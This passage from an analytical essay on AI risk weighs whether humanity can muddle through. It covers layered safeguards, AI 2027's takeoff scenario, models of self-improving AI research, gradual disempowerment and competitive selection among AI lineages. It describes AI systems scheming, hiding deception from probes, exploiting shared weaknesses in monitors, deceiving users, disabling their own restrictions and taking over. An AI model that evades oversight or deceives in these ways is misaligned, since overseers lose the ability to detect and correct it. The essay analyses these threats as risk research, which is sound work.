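- the problem is technically harder than it first seemed.

Schubert himself says AI is "possibly" a case where people may not see the danger clearly. The race between companies and countries fits the fourth item, and most alignment researchers would say the last one fits too. His general point still holds, but people will probably show less foresight about AI than about the average problem.

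In his essay on success without dignity, Holden Karnofsky considers the possibility that people try to make AI safe but do so clumsily. He assumes that the field of AI safety barely grows and produces no surprising insight, and still gives humanity a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover. Developers might train some AI systems to report others that seem dangerous, and check a random sample of the reports in depth to discourage false ones. They might also attack their own models to find weaknesses, or train them on measurements of their internal states. Karnofsky compares such measures to a mosquito net with large holes. The holes are worrying, but the person under the net may still not catch malaria.

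He considers three objections: that AI could quickly become far more powerful than its supervisors, that human-level AI may inevitably have ambitious aims of its own, and that a few misaligned systems might cause a catastrophe even when well-behaved ones greatly outnumber them. He gives each less than an even chance of being right, but the chance that at least one is right could still be high. If each independently had a 40% chance, and any one were enough to defeat his picture, the chance that his picture was wrong would be 1 − 0.6^3, or about 78%.

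Similar arithmetic shows how much protection several weak safeguards give. Suppose three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous failures. If they miss independently, only 0.1% of failures (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) get past all three. If they always miss the same failures, 10% get past all three, and two of the safeguards add no protection. Most real cases lie between these extremes. The table below assumes that each safeguard misses 10% of failures overall, that some share of failures gets past every safeguard for a common reason, and that each safeguard's other misses are independent.

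| Failures that slip past every safeguard for a common reason | Failures that all three miss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 1% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% |

A weakness shared by three safeguards that affects only one failure in a hundred raises their combined miss rate about tenfold, and adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly reduce it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the same point about alignment research, which increasingly relies on layers of protection because no single technique guarantees safety. It checks seven techniques against seven ways of failing to see how much their weaknesses overlap.

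The table is also based on failures happening by accident, but a hacker, or an AI system trying to avoid detection, would look for the common weakness and use it every time.

In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the widely read blogger Scott Alexander describes the scenario he considers most likely, in which alignment narrowly succeeds. AI systems as good as the best human researchers start working on alignment in the early 2030s. They mostly do good work, though a few behave in ways that look like scheming, and people argue over whether to call it that. The researchers never fully understand what happens inside a model, but they develop good probes, which are tests that read its internal activity for signs of deception. Developers then train models against the probes, which sometimes makes the models honest and sometimes teaches them to hide their deception from the probes. Together with many other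 techniques, the probes overcome this problem, and by the time superintelligence arrives, people trust it to do the rest of the alignment work.

Alexander gives a 20% chance that the first AI systems past the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity. He would put it at 50% if companies did only as much safety work as ordinary commercial incentives required, so he attributes much of the difference to their extra effort. He compares the many possible ways of winning to layers of Swiss cheese, since misalignment would have to get through all of them. But he also says that the probes succeed partly because good things are correlated "in a very lucky way". If good outcomes tend to occur together, bad ones probably do too, and the layers then protect less than their number suggests. He admits that his optimism may come from not understanding the techniques well enough to see their flaws.

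His story also gives only limited support to anyone who expects a middle outcome. The path is very muddled, but it leads to trusted superintelligence by about the late 2030s, and a middle outcome would probably not last long after that.

### Ozone and nuclear weapons

The response to ozone loss is among the best precedents for repair on a global scale. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most sprays that contained them in 1978, but world production continued. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, which the theory had not predicted. Two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, at first a partial fix that would only halve production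 of the main gases. They later tightened it several times until it phased those gases out, and scientists now expect the Antarctic ozone layer to recover around the 2060s.

The phase-out of ozone-depleting gases is an excellent example of Lindblom's small steps adding up, but the conditions were unusually favorable. A handful of companies made most of the gases, and they could develop substitutes. The harm built up over decades. Chemists also had a theory before they saw the damage, so they knew where to look for the cause. AI alignment has no substitute product ready, and its theory is much weaker.

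Nuclear weapons are a more doubtful precedent. In November 1979 American warning computers showed a massive Soviet missile attack because a training scenario had entered the live system. The military moved testing to a separate site, but seven months later a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm. In 1983 Soviet satellites reported five American missiles after sunlight reflected off high clouds, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided the report was wrong and told his superiors so. Engineers could repair each fault once they found it, but the next alarm had a different cause, and in 1983 much depended on Petrov's judgement.

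A commenter on Schubert's post objects to calling this a disaster that people foresaw and found a way to avoid. The world had several close calls, and then the Soviet Union collapsed, which surprised nearly everyone.

Any record of survival is also hard to interpret, because only survivors can look back on one. If the annual chance of a nuclear war that kills everybody were 0.1%, humanity would have about a 92% chance of surviving eighty years. If it were 2%, the chance would be about 20%. Someone who began by thinking these two risk levels equally likely and took the clean record at face value would now be about 82% confident that the lower one is correct. But anyone alive to ask the question sees a clean record in either case. If that means the record is no evidence either way, confidence should stay at 50%.

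Philosophers disagree about how much of the evidence this objection removes. It has less force for nuclear war than for human extinction, since even a very large nuclear war would probably leave people alive to remember it, so the absence of one is real evidence. Near misses are also evidence, because people in both safe and dangerous worlds can count them, and dangerous worlds should have more. Even at face value, though, the record is weak support, because it leaves an 18% chance that we are in the world where the odds of getting through another eighty years are one in five.

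### Four conditions for repair

The main reply to the argument from repair is that repair usually works, but a long record of success is weak evidence about the worlds where AI kills us. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth describes the normal loop in technical fields, where people try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it until it works. He writes that if this loop can handle alignment, we probably survive. The worlds where AI kills us are therefore mostly ones where the loop breaks down. The ways he says it can break imply four conditions for repair. People must be able to see the failure, survive it, understand it and correct it before the next one.

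Early jet travel illustrates these conditions. In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, broke up in the air near Elba. Engineers guessed at the cause, modified the fleet and returned it to service in March. In April a second Comet broke up near Naples. The engineers had not understood the first failure, so their modifications did not fix it. They found the cause, metal fatigue, only after repeatedly pressurising a fuselage in a water tank until it cracked. Aviation could recover from the failed repair because both crashes were visible and their harm was limited to the people on board.

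Wentworth sees the most basic danger in problems that developers don't notice. He imagines a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages he sees. They fix some errors and suppress the messages for the rest, which leaves customers worse off. He argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, works similarly. It rewards answers that look good, so it removes the faults people notice and favours the ones they systematically overlook. A model that behaved well in order to deceive its trainers would be a more extreme case. One objection is that real organisations constantly hide problems, yet humanity has survived. Wentworth replies that wiping out humanity was hard with twentieth-century technology.

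That reply raises the condition of survival, which has no counterpart in ordinary engineering. Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that threats of this size share features that make ordinary risk management ineffective. Repair depends on warnings that are large enough to alarm people but small enough to leave them in control. Alexander gives even odds that such a warning, as frightening as the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the start of COVID-19, will come before the point of no return. A reckless misaligned AI might provide one, but a more patient one would wait. People could also dismiss small failures, such as a crashed self-driving car, as ordinary bugs.

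People can fail to understand a new technology even when everyone is honest. In another of Wentworth's examples, somebody asks an AI for a cheap home fusion generator and gets one that works perfectly. Nobody thinks to ask whether the design could also be used to make a bomb, and by the time people find out that it could, the plans have spread widely. An AI adviser could answer that question if asked, but people may be unable to check its answers. Wentworth compares them to a medieval lord who watches an enemy make gunpowder. One adviser tells him that the powder will explode, another says that the enemy is performing a ceremony to see distant places, and the lord doesn't know enough to tell who is right.

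Timing can break the loop of finding and fixing problems in two ways. Harm may appear too slowly for anyone to connect it with its cause, as with leaded petrol, which made engines run better but damaged people's brains for decades. Or systems may change so fast that each fix is for a model no longer in use. Wentworth takes a possible sudden jump in capability seriously, but he thinks hidden problems are a more robust way for the loop to fail.

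This is a strong account of how repair could break down, but it doesn't estimate how often it will. Wentworth's conclusion, that most of the danger lies in worlds where iteration fails, would be true even if such worlds were rare. He also tends to treat the loop as either working or broken, but training on human feedback may well fix some problems while hiding others, and the balance between the two has to be found by experiment. *Creating worlds where iterative alignment succeeds* (2022), a blog post responding to him, argues that thinking harder in advance is unlikely to do better, because errors creep into any long chain of reasoning that nobody checks against the world. On that view, the useful work is to make trial and error possible in more of the places where it now fails, for instance by finding ways to expose hidden faults while systems are still weak.

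Even people who have tried to work out how far repeated partial fixes could go are unsure. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025) examines whether careful developers could start with a fairly powerful AI that accepts correction in familiar settings and improve it step by step until it accepts correction everywhere. The author still expects that an attempt to build a superintelligence of this kind would be reckless and probably fail.

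Barak is more hopeful, but his reasoning also leaves little room for endless repairs that never fully succeed or fail. He suggests that when AI systems help to build their successors, the degree of misalignment will change continuously from one version to the next. He finds it hard to believe that the rate of change will be exactly zero, so he expects misalignment either to shrink or to grow. He thinks developers can make it shrink with enough investment.

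## The reply that AI improving AI would end the middle period

If AI systems help to build their successors, the number of mistakes people can correct depends on how quickly one version follows another. Some critics of muddling through expect new versions to come too quickly for people to correct any. They can accept that slow adoption, close rivals and partial fixes describe the present well, because they expect the middle period to last only until AI can do AI research without human help. In their view, capability would then grow faster than regulators, courts and companies could respond, and within a few years the world would be far better or far worse than muddling through would leave it.

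### One takeoff with two endings

The most detailed version of this story is *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Scott Alexander and colleagues. In their scenario, an invented American company called OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up the company's own research. They measure the speed-up with a multiplier, which is the number of weeks OpenBrain would need without AI to match one week of algorithmic progress with AI.

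| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's best AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | A knowledgeable but scatterbrained coding agent | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Almost as good as the top human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Better than any human coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Hundreds of thousands of copies working as a company within the company | 10 |
| September 2027 | Better than any human at AI research | 50 |

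In the scenario AI 2027, the pace of progress rises much less than the amount of labour. In March 2027 a fictional company, OpenBrain, runs 200,000 copies of its AI, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at thirty times normal speed. This only quadruples the pace of progress, because the company also needs good research ideas and computing power for experiments. Even so, by December 2027 it has an AI that is much better than the best humans at every mental task. AI 2027 says the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, which at the slow end would mean about five years.

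The humans fall behind well before December. They need several days to check one day of the March system's work, so the backlog keeps growing. By September the newest model is secretly trying to make its successor serve its own aims. Researchers find signs of this, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using the model, with a Chinese rival only two months behind.

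In the race ending, the committee carries on, the successor serves the AI instead of the company, and AI systems eventually wipe out humanity. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes six to four to slow down. Researchers catch the model in contradictory lies and shut it down. They replace it with a weaker model that reasons in English, so they can read its plans, and use the weaker model to develop aligned successors. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, only four months later than in the race ending, and by 2029 robots are commonplace and poverty is disappearing. Neither ending leaves more than a year or two for muddling through.

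*AI 2027* acknowledges that its hopeful slowdown ending was harder to write than its race ending, because it had to reach a good outcome from a bad starting position. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the race ending the only realistic path and says the slowdown ending depends on "wildly optimistic miracles".

The title of *AI 2027* has misled some readers about its forecast. A note added in November 2025 explains that 2027 was the modal year for artificial general intelligence at the time of publication, and that the median forecasts were somewhat later. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. In an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he describes a trade-off between being right and being specific, since a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one. *AI 2027* was meant to be as plausible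 as it could be at its level of detail. If 2027 passes without an explosion in AI research, that will count against the forecast's dates much more than against its mechanism.

### Why a gradual curve might not help

Alexander replied directly to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. He expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and to come out of it able to do most of what Narayanan and Kapoor think it can't.

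They had written that automation of AI research would probably increase gradually, without a single moment when self-improvement begins. Alexander agrees, and says his group's model has no sudden jumps either. But growth can be continuous and still very fast. He compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which nobody would want to ski down even though each point is only slightly higher than the next.

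He also disputes the evidence from hospitals and courts. He thinks the most aggressive users will set the pace, not the cautious institutions Narayanan and Kapoor looked at. He cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to approve it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures mix trivial uses with serious ones. In an American Medical Association survey, only about 12% of doctors in 2024 said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

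Alexander's case depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, then by governments and armed forces, and not on adoption by doctors. An AI company faces little regulation, knows the technology better than anyone and can use a new model on the day it finishes training. The forty years that factory owners took to reorganise around electric motors are therefore a poor guide to how fast such a company can adopt its own product.

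Some writers go further and deny that transformative AI and a familiar world could coexist. They point to animal advocates who expect AI to make cultivated meat (meat grown from cells) cheap while farm lobbies and regulators keep obstructing it. That forecast assumes AI will transform laboratory research but not lobbying, regulation or campaigning, though a general intelligence could do those jobs too. These writers argue that either a natural barrier or a deliberate decision will slow AI progress, or superintelligence will make the world radically strange. If AI did research a hundred times faster than people do, it could complete five centuries of research in five years.

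This is a good objection to forecasts that change one thing and keep everything else the same. It has less force against a middle outcome, which requires humans to remain in charge but doesn't require the world to stay recognisable. Someone from 1520 would find the present very strange, yet humans are still in charge. The five-year figure also assumes that research is mostly thinking, but some research has to wait for physical processes such as cell division, which don't run a hundred times faster when the scientist thinks faster.

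In *Import AI 458*, the text of a lecture at Oxford, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) challenges his audience to "tell me how the world stays normal". He predicts that AI systems will be able to design their own successors by December 2028, and says that if they do improve themselves, what used to take ten years might take one. Anthropic gains when people believe such forecasts, although Clark also says that an orderly worldwide slowdown would probably be a good thing.

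### A model of the loop

Economists who study research have a simple equation that shows when such a loop speeds up. Applied to AI software, it is:

dA/dt = d · A^(1−b) · R^l

A is the level of software, measured by how much useful work a fixed set of chips can do with it, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. R is research effort. The exponent l measures how much additional effort helps, so doubling R multiplies the speed of progress by 2^l. The exponent b measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find as the software gets better. The constant d sets the overall pace.

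While people do the research, R can grow only as fast as companies hire. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software amounts to more or better researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for R and dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate proportional to A^(l−b). Growth speeds up when l/b is above 1, because each improvement adds more research capacity than the next one requires, and slows down when l/b is below 1.

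Suppose that b is 1 and that software first takes twelve months to double.

| | l = 0.8 | l = 1 | l = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling compared with the last | 15% longer | The same | 13% shorter |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 42 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |
| Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 20 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |

At l = 1.2 the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings, including the first, would fit within about 7.7 years. No real system can improve this way, because a chip can perform only so many operations a second and a task takes some minimum number of them. *AI 2027* allows for such limits. In one of its examples, the cost of training a given model halves every year until AI speeds up research a hundredfold, after which it halves every 3.65 days. This faster pace lasts for only five to ten halvings before progress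 levels off, so it ends within weeks.

The starting speed matters as much as the ratio. If automation cut the first doubling from twelve months to one, every figure in the table would fall to a twelfth. Even the decelerating case would then deliver a thousandfold gain in about twenty months, leaving a legislature little time to respond even though the growth rate was falling. With a twelve-month first doubling, even the accelerating case takes nearly six years to reach the same gain, which is long enough for several rounds of repair.

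Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined the ratio in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They used records of how much software had improved as research effort grew, and concluded that the feedback could outpace the rising difficulty of research. Later that year, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden put the ratio between 0.4 and 3.6, with a central estimate of 1.2.

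If b is 1 and the first doubling takes twelve months, every doubling happens within about fourteen months at the top of that range, while at the bottom the tenth doubling alone takes 42 years. If we spread the probability evenly across the range on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the ratio exceeds 1 is about 58%. Davidson and Houlden also allowed for an initial jump in speed and for eventual limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. Their inputs are largely judgements, but anyone who considers a fast loop nearly certain, or nearly impossible, needs evidence that Davidson and Houlden did not have.

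### Chips and experiments

In the equation, better software raises research effort in full proportion, but researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Suppose R equals A^s · C^(1−s), where C is the computing power available for experiments and s, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of thinking relative to experiments. With C fixed, growth speeds up only if s·l is above b. At l = 1.2 and b = 1, s would have to be more than 83%. If thinking and experiments had equal weight, s·l would be 0.6, and growth would slow sharply.

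Nobody knows how far extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this from data on leading AI companies. Under one set of assumptions, researchers and computing power could replace each other quite easily. Under another, which accounted for the growing size of the most advanced models, they could hardly replace each other at all. Better software would ease the shortage somewhat by letting each chip run more experiments, but testing a new method on a very large model would still require a very large training run.

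"AI 2027" attributes about half of recent AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power, so a tenfold speed-up in algorithmic progress raises the overall pace only about fivefold. By September 2027 in the scenario, 300,000 copies of a superhuman researcher, each thinking fifty times faster than a person, speed up algorithmic progress by only about fifty times. A critic could reasonably put that speed-up at five times instead, but there is no better evidence for five than for fifty.

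Research culture might be another limit. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that AI researchers have often crowded around popular ideas, and that they neglected neural networks for decades. A hundred thousand copies of one model could have even less varied opinions than human researchers do. Alexander accepts this as a possible risk but sees no reason to think it is more likely in AI research than in other work.

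People who check the work also slow it down. Clark describes a company whose staff now spend more of their time verifying what AI produces, and says that humans often hold the systems back. A company can remove that limit at any time by checking less, and a two-month lead over a rival is a strong reason to do so. Relying on human review to keep the loop slow therefore means assuming that companies will keep doing it.

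### Limits outside the system

Narayanan and Kapoor's own answer doesn't depend on any of these quantities. They write in the guide that many limits on an AI system's power are, and should be, outside the system, so it cannot overcome them by improving its own design. Rewriting its code would not give a model a licence to practise medicine or the results of trials that have not been run. They therefore hardly discuss self-improvement, which Alexander treats as the main point of disagreement.

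Some limits restrict what a finished AI system can do in the world, while others restrict building it. Licences, liability and slow-moving organisations are limits of the first kind. They do little to stop an AI company from automating its own research, because nearly all of that work happens on computers the company controls. But building the system also requires chips, electricity and real-world data from outside the company, and shortages of these slow the cycle of AI improving AI. Without such shortages, AI could become vastly more capable while hospitals and courts changed very little. The world would then depend on external rules written for far less capable systems to contain it.

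Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Narayanan moved this qualification into the main argument in a July 2026 keynote to a machine-learning conference in Seoul, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026). He said the framework is correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example of what could cause one. He added that people should take the possibility seriously, but that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

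He uses "discontinuity" to mean that AI's future effects would look very different from those of past technologies. Alexander's smooth but steep curve could produce such effects, so their shared expectation of gradual automation doesn't resolve their disagreement. The qualification also limits the framework, which remains a good account of what to expect if the loop is slow or never starts, but can't be used to show that the loop will be slow. Someone who sees a 40% chance of a fast loop within fifteen years has to keep that 40% in the forecast, however persuasive they find the history of electricity.

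### AI that organises its own adoption

Alexander also argues that AI can help people remove the external limits. He expects a company with superintelligence to use it to influence officials and cut red tape, and he sees government staff's use of AI as the start of a second feedback loop.

The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* shows how this might work. In February 2028 America and China create special economic zones where the usual rules don't apply. AI systems design robots and manage the conversion of car factories to build them. They telephone suppliers to track every part, watch factory workers through cameras, and tell them how to install each machine. OpenBrain aims for a million robots a month by the middle of the year. Superintelligent assistants at the Food and Drug Administration speed up the approval of medicines. *AI 2027* notes that a car factory already produces its own weight in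 cars in less than a year, and suggests that a fully robotic economy could copy itself at least as quickly.

This reply seriously challenges the comparison with electricity. Unlike an electric motor, a general AI could tell a factory owner how to rearrange the building, retrain the staff while he did it, and pass on lessons from one factory to every other the same day. Firms spent decades experimenting to find the right arrangement for electric power, and with AI that process could be much shorter.

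But in the scenario, AI still needs governments to create the zones, and they do so because each fears the other. Without that fear, they might keep the rules. Superintelligent officials could read an application in seconds, but clinical trials could still be slow, and people who want different things would still disagree. The rejoinder works well against limits that come from ignorance or poor coordination. When a limit is a political choice, AI can remove it only if people give way or if the AI has enough power to ignore them.

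### What a short middle would imply

If the loop is fast, a middle outcome becomes much less likely beyond the first few years after it starts. Concluding that the outcome would be catastrophic requires a further premise, such as that the AI systems end up with aims hostile to humanity, or that a few people use obedient ones to seize permanent control. The two endings of *AI 2027* share the same takeoff up to October 2027, then differ in whether people notice that the AI is misaligned and manage to correct the problem. Even in the hopeful ending, there is a danger of a few people seizing control, because a committee of perhaps twenty executives and officials controls the most powerful systems on Earth.

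Whether fast self-improvement leads to catastrophe or near-utopia can decide which outcome is most likely. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that it ends the middle period by 2045, and ignores every other way the period could end. If a quarter of those cases end in catastrophe and the rest in near-utopia, the forecast is 45% near-utopia, 40% middle period and 15% catastrophe. If three quarters end in catastrophe, the forecast is 45% catastrophe, 40% middle period and 15% near-utopia. The middle period is not the most likely outcome in either case. Alexander, who helped write a scenario in which AI kills everyone, gives only a 20% chance that the first systems past the point of no return will want to kill everyone.

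Speed also affects the further premise. A fast loop leaves less time to notice deception or test a repair, and more reason to trust systems that nobody has fully checked. For that reason the AI Futures Project wants governments to slow the loop down. The group's July 2026 plan, reported in Axios' *First look* (2026), would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander's own commentary, the plan depends on a joint regulatory regime between the United States and China. This would restore some of the time for repair that the scenario takes away, but two rival powers would have to take a large step together before the failure it is meant to prevent.

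## The reply that competition would push humans aside even if change is gradual

Some critics think muddling through wouldn't last even if governments spread the development of superintelligence over a decade, or if AI research proved hard to speed up. They accept a slow takeoff with many developers, and their argument doesn't require any single AI system to seize power. They think competition, which others count on as a safeguard, would push humans aside, because companies and countries that handed more work and decisions to AI would beat those that didn't. Each step would look sensible to whoever took it, and after enough steps people could no longer go back.

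The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an early version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argued that machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, so a society that relies on it may drift towards targets that only resemble what people want. For instance, a police force under orders to reduce reported crime can do so by discouraging people from reporting it. Christiano called this drift "going out with a whimper" and doubted that failure would come from a malicious system taking its creators by surprise. He added that training can also produce patterns of behaviour that spread because they expand their own influence, and that these could end in a sudden breakdown.

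In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he explained why people couldn't eventually take the work back. They would have no other way to get it done, and the AI systems doing it could stop them. By then, almost everyone active in the world would be an AI system, and so would oppose the change.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, described futures in which humanity dies out although no one person or machine is the cause. He focused on processes, such as wars and economies, that run in much the same way whoever carries out each part. In his "production web", companies automate to work faster and trade with one another until together they can supply everything they need. Shutting down one harmful company would achieve little if another competitor replaced it. The obvious objection is that a company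 could automate fully, join the web, produce as efficiently as the rest and still spend its profits on its human shareholders. Much of the later debate is about whether a company could do this under competition.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why economies, cultures and states now serve people tolerably well. The first is that people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The second is that the systems need human work and thought to function, so they have to keep people alive, fairly healthy and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason may well matter more, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without human work and thought.

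In the United States, pay for work has made up about 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A café's customers can afford coffee because somebody else pays them to work. If AI does that work more cheaply, the money no longer goes mainly to workers. A company that insisted on close human oversight would lose ground to rivals that didn't. People would also have less reason to train for jobs they expected AI to take, which would make them easier to replace.

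Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. If people's income tripled while the economy grew a hundredfold, their share of all spending would fall from 70% to about 2%. This relative disempowerment could feel like prosperity. Disempowerment becomes absolute if businesses run by AI for AI outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse only when AI can do nearly every task. Rising wages over the next few years would therefore be weak evidence against their argument, which makes the argument hard to test before it matters. But the argument requires AI to replace people almost everywhere, because if a few essential tasks still needed people, those who did them could demand a great deal in return.

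Culture also depends on people. A movement that persuades its followers to starve soon dies out, and this has always limited how harmful an idea can become. AI systems could spread an idea without needing living believers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, developers trained later models on text that included those posts, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out Sydney in other companies' systems. This shows that a cultural pattern can spread partly through machines, but it is weak evidence that people would lose control of culture, because human fascination made Sydney famous and companies learned to suppress it.

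States need citizens to pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped produce public education and voting rights, and they point to states that can ignore their people because they live on oil revenue. Soldiers and officials can also refuse an order, which AI replacements might not do. Norway is a partial counterexample, since it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway still taxes its citizens and needs them to work, so it hasn't faced the situation Kulveit and colleagues fear.

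People usually expect one of these systems to correct another. For example, if wages disappear, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the state would then have power over its citizens just as it stopped needing them. Companies could also use their new wealth to influence policy and public opinion, as tobacco firms did for decades. In a follow-up, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit calls the usual response a shell game because each proposed solution is reasonable by itself but relies on a system that also needs people less and less.

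Kulveit and colleagues suggest remedies such as compulsory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but they expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more such a rule costs, the more companies gain by evading it, and a country that gives up the economic benefits of AI may find itself weaker than countries that don't. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. That is a serious problem for a forecast that relies on partial fixes, although people in 1959 had no plan for ozone loss either. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to expect pressure to push humans aside, but they don't measure that pressure or show that nothing could offset it.

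### Selection among AI lineages

Raemon's case against muddling through, in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, relies more on evolution than on institutions. He grants that the first superintelligent systems are somewhat kind, that experiments on weaker systems are informative, that defensive technology catches early attempts at runaway growth, and that the Earth is a protected zone. He assumes only that nobody fully solves alignment before partly aligned AI systems dominate the solar system.

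The argument assumes that people or AI systems can easily copy and modify digital minds. It also assumes that at least a few lineages of such minds will try to take as many resources as they can, that their copies will tend to do the same, and that no authority is strong enough to stop them. It concludes that when the solar system's untapped resources run out, the lineages that took the most will own most of what there is, even if other lineages had kinder intentions.

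Raemon borrows the economist Robin Hanson's idea that the present is a "dream time", in which wealth has grown faster than population for a few centuries. The surplus lets people spend money on outsiders and on beautiful, inefficient buildings. Population can catch up quickly when minds are software. If it did, the surplus would disappear, and the kindness that depends on it might too.

He gives no growth rates, but the selection step can be worked out in general terms. If an expansive type starts with 1% of all resources and grows at a yearly rate g while everything else grows at h, the ratio of its resources to the rest is multiplied by (1+g)/(1+h) each year. It therefore reaches half of the total after ln(99) / ln((1+g)/(1+h)) years.

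| Yearly growth of the expansive type | Yearly growth of the rest | Years to reach half, from 1% | Years to reach half, from one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 10% | 255 | 767 |
| 40% | 30% | 62 | 186 |
| 100% | 50% | 16 | 48 |

It helps little that nearly all AI systems are restrained at first. If unrestrained systems start out ten thousand times rarer, they take only three times as long to outnumber the rest. The gap between the two growth rates matters far more. If unrestrained systems grow 12% a year and restrained ones 10%, people have two and a half centuries to notice and respond. If the rates are 100% and 50%, people have sixteen years.

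The same formula gives the growth rates that Raemon's guess of 10 to 80 years requires. For the expansive type to go from 1% to half in 80 years, its size relative to the rest would have to grow by about 6% a year, which is roughly how fast China's economy grew relative to the rest of the world's from 1980 to 2010. For it to happen in 10 years, that relative size would have to grow by about 58% a year, a rate no large economy has ever approached.

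He calls the conclusion a moderately confident guess, says he has a great deal of doubt about the model behind it, and asks for counterarguments. In a footnote, he says that eighty years and the favorable assumptions he started from are both very unrealistic, because he expects things to go worse and faster.

The calculation also shows that policing could work if it started early. In every row, the expansive type still has only about 9% of the total halfway through the wait. If an authority noticed the type then and cut its growth to match everyone else's, its share would stay at about 9%. An authority that waited until the type held half of all resources would face an opponent as rich as everyone else combined. The threat to the middle depends on how large the growth gap is and on whether anyone can police it early.

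A group whose share of wealth falls needn't become poorer. In the last row, the slower group's wealth grows about 650-fold in the sixteen years it takes to lose its majority. Raemon answers that growth has to end, and that in the fast case it ends soon, since an economy growing at 50% a year becomes a billion times larger in 51 years. Once growth ends, one lineage can gain wealth only if another loses it.

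One of his commenters points out that if people could defend a region of space against any attacker, they would survive but lose the rest of the universe. Daily life on Earth might then look like a middle outcome, though the loss could still be an existential catastrophe.

### Ordinary mistakes under pressure

Competition could also end a period of muddling through before any slow decline was complete. Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research describes how this could happen in *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025). In his scenario, developers can align transformative AI well enough to gain a great strategic advantage from it, but don't know how to align superintelligence. Getting from transformative AI to superintelligence takes between six months and three years, and at least three companies are within six months of one another in their progress.

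AI agents in this story regularly deceive their users and try to switch off their own restrictions. No single failure is bad enough to make anyone stop using them, because each time the benefits exceed the harm. Then several dangers grow at once: war between states, misuse by a malicious group, a company or country too powerful for others to restrain, and AI that nobody controls. Everyone understands that the situation is dangerous but can explain why a rival left them no choice. Eventually one of the dangers becomes a catastrophe. Hobbhahn can't say which, and he finds that unsatisfying because nobody can be sure what to prepare for.

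Most of Hobbhahn's story is muddling through. People make small repairs and continue because each one works well enough to justify the next system. The story moves faster than the slow decay that Kulveit and Raemon describe, and much of the time pressure that drives it would disappear if the transition took decades. Hobbhahn also says that it is his median scenario for catastrophe, not his median scenario overall, and that AI development could plausibly go very well. Someone could accept every detail as the most likely way for AI to go wrong and still think a middle outcome is the most probable future.

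### Who would own the machines

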